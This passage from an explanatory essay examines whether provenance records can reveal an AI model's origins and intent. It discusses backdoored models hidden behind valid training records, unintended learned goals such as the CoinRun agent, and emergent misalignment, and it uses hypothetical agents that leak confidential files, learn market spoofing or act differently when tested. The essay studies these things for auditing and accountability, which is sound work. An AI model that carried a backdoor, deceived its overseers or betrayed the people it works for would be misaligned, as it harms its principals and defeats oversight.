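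A signed record is still only the developer's claim about what happened. With ordinary software, an outsider can often check it by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for training. Computers round off fractions, so the order of addition can change the last digit of the result, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. These differences grow over millions of steps, so two runs that follow the same recorded procedure produce different weights.

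Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, conclude that a hash identifies a model file but doesn't show how it was made. An attacker who controlled the training computers could produce a backdoored model with a valid record. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check repeatable steps, such as data preparation, and reserving special measures for the training itself, such as secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which data. In April 2026 they wrote that such hardware signing did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

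Smaller systems show what verifying a model's training might involve. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains a model in a fixed sequence of steps and signs a list of everything that went into it. Users can't run their own code during training, because they could use it to falsify the record. This restriction would probably be unacceptable to a leading AI company, whose researchers constantly change their training code. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to tie additional training to particular data and rules.

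Companies also have reasons to keep their records private. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, data licences that forbid disclosure, and the risk of lawsuits. They propose signed statements that reveal only selected facts about a model's origins, but expect that regulators or customers may have to insist on them.

### Is this the documented model?

A good training record is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether it describes the model answering today. Customers who use a model through its developer's service don't have its weights, and the developer can change them without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. Secure hardware could in principle sign a hash of the weights it had loaded, and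 a customer could compare that hash with the one in the training record.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the file's hash. Some publishers, including NVIDIA, sign their models. But instead of the published weights, many people run a compressed copy that fits on an ordinary computer, and that copy often comes from someone other than the publisher.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. The original weights and any other data used in the compression were available for 148, but all 198 left out details of the software environment, which the file format has no place for.

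The problem looks fixable. For four collections, Liu and Tsai worked out what was missing, mainly one compiler setting and the exact compression recipe, and then reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. Compression, unlike training, can be made repeatable, and the setting that achieved this hardly affected the quality of the model they measured. A match would show that whoever compressed the model had added nothing to it. It would not reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because the reproduced file would contain the backdoor too.

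### Honest training with an unexpected result

Even if the developer is honest, the record is complete and the customer is running the right model, training may still have produced behaviour nobody wanted. Nobody sabotaged the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of towards the coin. An accurate record would have shown that the training levels had the coin at the right-hand end, and a careful reader might have seen the danger, but it is much easier to see afterwards.

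Language models can generalise in stranger ways. Nief and colleagues mention two findings by Jan Betley and colleagues. Models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code became misaligned on unrelated subjects, and models trained on outdated names for birds sometimes answered as if they were living in a past century. The insecure code was bad material, but the bird names were harmless, so a record that listed them would have given little warning.

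Knowing exactly which trait a teacher model has may not reveal what its student has learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers that favoured particular colours, animals or cities. In one case, a teacher that preferred emerald increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons (75.3%), some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. Someone who read "emerald" in the training record and tested only for emerald could have missed the student's larger shift towards green.

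Chance also affects how a model turns out. Kitkana and Arora trained their digit network 100 times by the same method, varying only the random elements. The worst network recognised 26% of digits and the best 76%. A description of the method would be identical for both, so only a test could tell them apart.

These are mostly preferences and skills in small experiments. They show that an honest record of how a model was made can't replace examining the model, but not how often ordinary training gives a large commercial model an aim of its own.

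Records become useful again once a test has found a problem. In 2023, researchers at Stanford identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many other models. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software linked the dataset to those models. Similarly, a company that found its sales agent had picked up a bad goal in training could test the agent's model again, but without records it wouldn't know which other models had learned from the same data.

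## Can intent be inferred from records alone?

Even a complete record of an agent's training and actions wouldn't include a statement of its aim. Courts can't observe a defendant's intent either, but they still convict people of crimes that require it, inferring it from what the defendant did and how the defendant prepared. If the same inference worked for AI agents, good enough provenance would reveal intent, and people who want to judge agents by provenance could rely on the same evidence as people who want to judge them by intent.

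### A crime that depends on intent

Michael Coscia was a commodities trader whose software placed and withdrew orders within fractions of a second. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader who places a large order and cancels it a moment later has committed a crime if they planned to cancel it all along, but not if they simply changed their mind. The exchange's record of the order could be identical in both cases.

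The court illustrates the scheme with a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders, many of them also using software, see what looks like a glut, and the price falls. Once his small order has gone through, he cancels the large ones. He can then reverse the scheme to sell the corn at a higher price.

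Coscia did this with copper and other commodities. In one round, he pushed the price of copper up with large buy orders and sold five contracts. He then placed sell orders for 184 contracts to push the price down, and bought five back more cheaply. The round took about two thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, his programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made him $1.4 million.

### What each kind of evidence added

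The question was what Coscia had intended when his programs placed the orders. Provenance wasn't in dispute, since both sides agreed which user identities belonged to him and the traders who worked for him, and the exchanges had records of the orders.

He traded on two exchanges. The charges covered only the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury also saw figures from the Intercontinental Exchange:

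| | Large orders | Small orders |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | 24,814 | 6,782 |
| Share that led to a trade | 0.5% | About 52% |

The defence pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that nothing tangible separated Coscia's intent from theirs. This is a good argument about cancellation in general, because about 88% of all his orders led to no trade by the figures in the table, which is below that rate. An auditor who checked only his overall rate would have had no reason to suspect him.

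Coscia's trading stood out for the difference between his large and small orders. A compliance director at the exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia's small orders were about 100 times as likely to be filled as his large ones. His order-to-fill ratio, which compares the average size of the orders he showed with the average size of those filled, was about 1,600%, while other traders' ratios were between 91% and 264%. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

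These comparisons showed that his strategy was unusual, but an unusual strategy can be legal. The design of his software was more revealing. Coscia had commissioned two programs from a designer, Jeremiah Park, and they cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- part of a large order had gone through
- the small orders had gone through completely

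The time limit alone would have proved little. Traders legally use "fill-or-kill" orders, which are cancelled unless someone accepts them in full immediately. But a fill-or-kill order is meant to go through if it can. Coscia's second rule withdrew a large order just as somebody began to accept it, which makes little sense for a trader who wants the trade. The third rule suggests that the large orders were there to help the small ones succeed, since it withdrew the large orders once the small ones had gone through.

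Park also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. This was the closest thing to direct evidence of intent. Coscia's explanation was that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. When regulators asked why only the large orders had these cancelling rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the rules reduced his risk, which may well be true, but someone who never wanted the trades would also say this.

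His lawyer argued that the orders were real because anyone could accept them, and some people did. The court replied that his scheme was deceitful because he placed the large orders intending to cancel them, even if a few went through first.

The Seventh Circuit said that no single piece of evidence had to prove intent on its own, because a jury could consider all of it together. The court didn't rank the evidence, since it had to decide only whether a rational jury could have found intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The order records seem to have made innocent explanations unlikely, while the cancelling rules and Park's testimony showed the purpose of the pattern. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case with the order records alone.

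They proved Coscia's intent, and nobody had to ask whether his programs intended anything. He can't have thought about each of the 450,000 orders, but the court inferred a standing intention from the rules he had paid someone to write. Provenance revealed intent here because the evidence included his instructions for the software as well as the orders.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose a firm trains a model to trade copper, rewarding it only for profit. After millions of simulated trades, the model learns that placing large orders and quickly canceling them helps its small orders go through. Its order records could look exactly like Coscia's, but an investigator who opened the software would find billions of numbers and no rule about when to cancel. Nobody asked for a decoy, so nobody could testify about one as Park did. The reward for profit proves very little, because every trading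 firm wants a profit.

Investigators could still study the model's aim by intervening, as in Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. They could rerun the model in a simulated market where the small order is certain to go through. If it stopped placing large orders, that would be good evidence that it had used them to help the small one. But the spoofing law applies to a "person", and the experiment wouldn't show that any person at the firm intended to cancel the orders.

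The most useful records would then show what people at the firm learned and when. A test report that described the pattern, followed by an email approving the model for live trading, would bring someone at the firm much closer to Coscia's position. Even then, a defence lawyer could argue that the person knew the orders would be cancelled but didn't want that, and the law sometimes distinguishes between wanting a result and knowing it will happen.

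### Ten bitcoins for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose state of mind counts when software makes a contract. The case concerned 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether there for about 3,092 bitcoins, or roughly 10 bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

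The cause was an oversight at Quoine, which had changed some passwords without updating its own trading program. The program, which normally made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders, then couldn't get prices from other exchanges. The platform automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, and bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's.

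Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. That argument depended partly on what B2C2 had known, but nobody at the company knew about the trades as they happened.

The majority of the court considered the state of mind of the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen. His software normally calculated its prices from other orders on the platform and would have stopped working if there were too few, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had set the price to exploit that.

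It found that he hadn't, as Asia Law Network's case note also explains. In any case, the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the contract. Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling the trades.

In both cases, the reason behind the software's design mattered more than how suspicious its trades looked. Someone who saw only a sale at 250 times the market price might well have suspected B2C2 of setting a trap. Boonen's explanation for the fallback price suggested a more innocent reason, whereas the rules in Coscia's software made his conduct look worse. The courts also applied different tests. Coscia's jury had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while a Singapore court can find that someone knew of a mistake if it thinks the person was "probably aware" of it.

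The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input and couldn't develop its own responses. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts such software, where each step traces back to a programmer's decision, with machine-learning systems whose output may vary for the same input.

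Inferring intent depends on whether a person decided on the rule that produced the trade, and not really on whether the output varies. If a programmer wrote software that chooses among three prices at random, we could still ask why those three. Engineers can also make a trained model give the same answer every time without anyone having chosen that answer.

Part of the ruling would still be useful for trained models, because the court considered what the programmer, or whoever was running the software, learned at any time before the contract was made. Someone who discovers that a model is exploiting other people's mistakes, and keeps it running to profit, couldn't rely on not having known this when training ended.

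### Which plans fit the log?

Computer scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing start from rules that allow data to be used only for certain purposes. American hospital staff, for example, may use a patient's records for treatment but not for gossip. On their account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. A good result that nobody planned doesn't count.

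A survey tested this definition by asking people about a hospital worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% of the 187 respondents included in the analysis said the worker had obeyed a treatment-only rule. When the worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the worker had broken it. The questions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged these answers, but the responses suggest that a record of results isn't enough to establish purpose.

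To check a log, an auditor works out what someone pursuing only the permitted purpose could have done. The log rules out that purpose if:

*behaviours that fit the log ∩ behaviours that fit a best plan for the purpose = ∅*

The symbol ∅ means that the two sets have nothing in common. A log with gaps is consistent with more behaviours, so it rules out fewer purposes.

Tschantz and colleagues describe a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He takes an X-ray of a patient and sends it to his practice, and an auditor wants to know whether he did this to treat the patient or to earn the fee.

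In their model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise, the practice's analysis leads to a diagnosis with a probability of 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 points for treatment, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a number below 1. If that number is 0.9, the auditor gets the following results:

| What the log shows | Treatment value of sending the X-ray | Treatment value of the best alternative | Finding |
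|---|---|---|---|
| The X-ray was clear, but he sent it before making a diagnosis | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 12, from an immediate diagnosis | Not for treatment |
| The X-ray was unclear, and he sent it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 0, from stopping there | Could be for treatment |

A doctor who cared only about treatment would never have sent the clear X-ray, because sending it delayed the diagnosis and gained nothing. He would have sent the unclear one, but so would a doctor who wanted the fee. Tschantz and colleagues say that a doctor who sends the unclear X-ray has "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose, since some forbidden purpose will usually fit the same log. Their earlier paper, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), argues more generally that an auditor who can only observe behaviour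 can never be sure of the purpose behind it.

They suggest that auditors enforcing a ban on a particular purpose concentrate on actions that fit the forbidden purpose but no permitted one. The case against Coscia was much like this. Withdrawing large orders as soon as they began to go through fitted a plan to move the price, but very badly fitted a plan to trade on those orders.

The calculation depends on the auditor's model of the situation, including numbers the doctor could dispute. Suppose the practice's second opinion raised the value of a diagnosis from 12 to 14. Sending the clear X-ray would then be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, more than the 12 from an immediate diagnosis, so the log would no longer rule out treatment.

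The method also assumes that people plan perfectly. A tired doctor might send every X-ray to his practice out of habit, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that he hadn't been trying to treat the patient. Tschantz and colleagues admit that this standard is unrealistically high for people. The assumption is a serious problem for the price list too, because an honest agent that confused two addresses would fail to follow the best plan for its task.

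### The opposite goal fits too

Intent is even harder to infer if the agent can make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants if we don't know how rational it is. They wrote about AI systems that try to learn human preferences, but the result applies to any agent.

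They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into behaviour. If *π* is the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, an explanation fits when:

*p(R) = π*

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is very short, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

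Suppose the sales manager's agent has sent the price list to a competitor. At least three explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | Value of sending | Value of not sending | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor to have the list | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Sends it |
| The competitor not to have the list | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Sends it |
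| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Sends it regardless of value | Sends it |

The second explanation is absurd, since it describes a loyal agent that always does the opposite of what would help. But more observations can't rule it out, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would ever do.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's intent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe an explanation. Changing the first explanation into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The third is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe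 exactly how the agent falls short of rationality. For people, this includes how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

The result means that no one can establish an agent's aim from a log of its actions, however complete, without assuming something about how well the agent pursues its aims. It covers only behaviour, so someone who could examine the agent's internal workings might be able to infer more, although current methods for doing so are unreliable.

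### Where the missing assumptions come from

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act. No reasonable juror would believe that Coscia, a trader who made $1.4 million, badly wanted his large orders to go through and was so incompetent that he commissioned software to prevent it, even though the jury could have imagined this.

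We have less reason to make such assumptions about an AI agent, which may be brilliant at one task and careless at another. Experiments can show how competent the agent is, though they can't get around the theorem by themselves, since rerunning the agent only produces more behaviour. Suppose the agent chooses the right recipient in 995 of 1,000 test emails, including many with similar addresses. Confusion then becomes a less likely explanation for the price list, if we assume that the agent is about as careful in real work as in tests. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and it is reasonable unless the agent can tell that it is being tested.

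Design documents also help, because they describe what the developer rewarded. If a company trained its sales agent by rewarding it for keeping customers, training is unlikely to have produced an agent that wants to keep them but systematically drives them away. Training strengthens behaviour that earns the reward, and such an agent would have earned little. But the agent may have learned to want something else that earned the same reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the end of the level.

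Base rates also help in inferring intent. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, an agent sent a confidential file to a competitor, 20 times because it was disloyal and 980 times because it was confused. In the case under investigation, the agent first removed the word "confidential" from the file name. Suppose disloyal agents do this half the time and confused ones 1% of the time, perhaps while tidying up file names. We would expect about 10 such cases from each group, so the chance that this agent was disloyal is about 50%. If 200 of the 1,000 agents had been disloyal, we would expect 100 such cases from disloyal agents and 8 from confused ones, and the chance would be about 93%.

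The same log entry can therefore justify an accusation in one company and only a closer look in another. Nobody yet has reliable base rates for disloyal agents in ordinary offices, and experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour can't provide them. Prosecutors in Coscia's case could compare him with other traders on the same exchange. A similar comparison at the sales manager's company would require records of how many other agents had handled confidential files, including those that never caused trouble.
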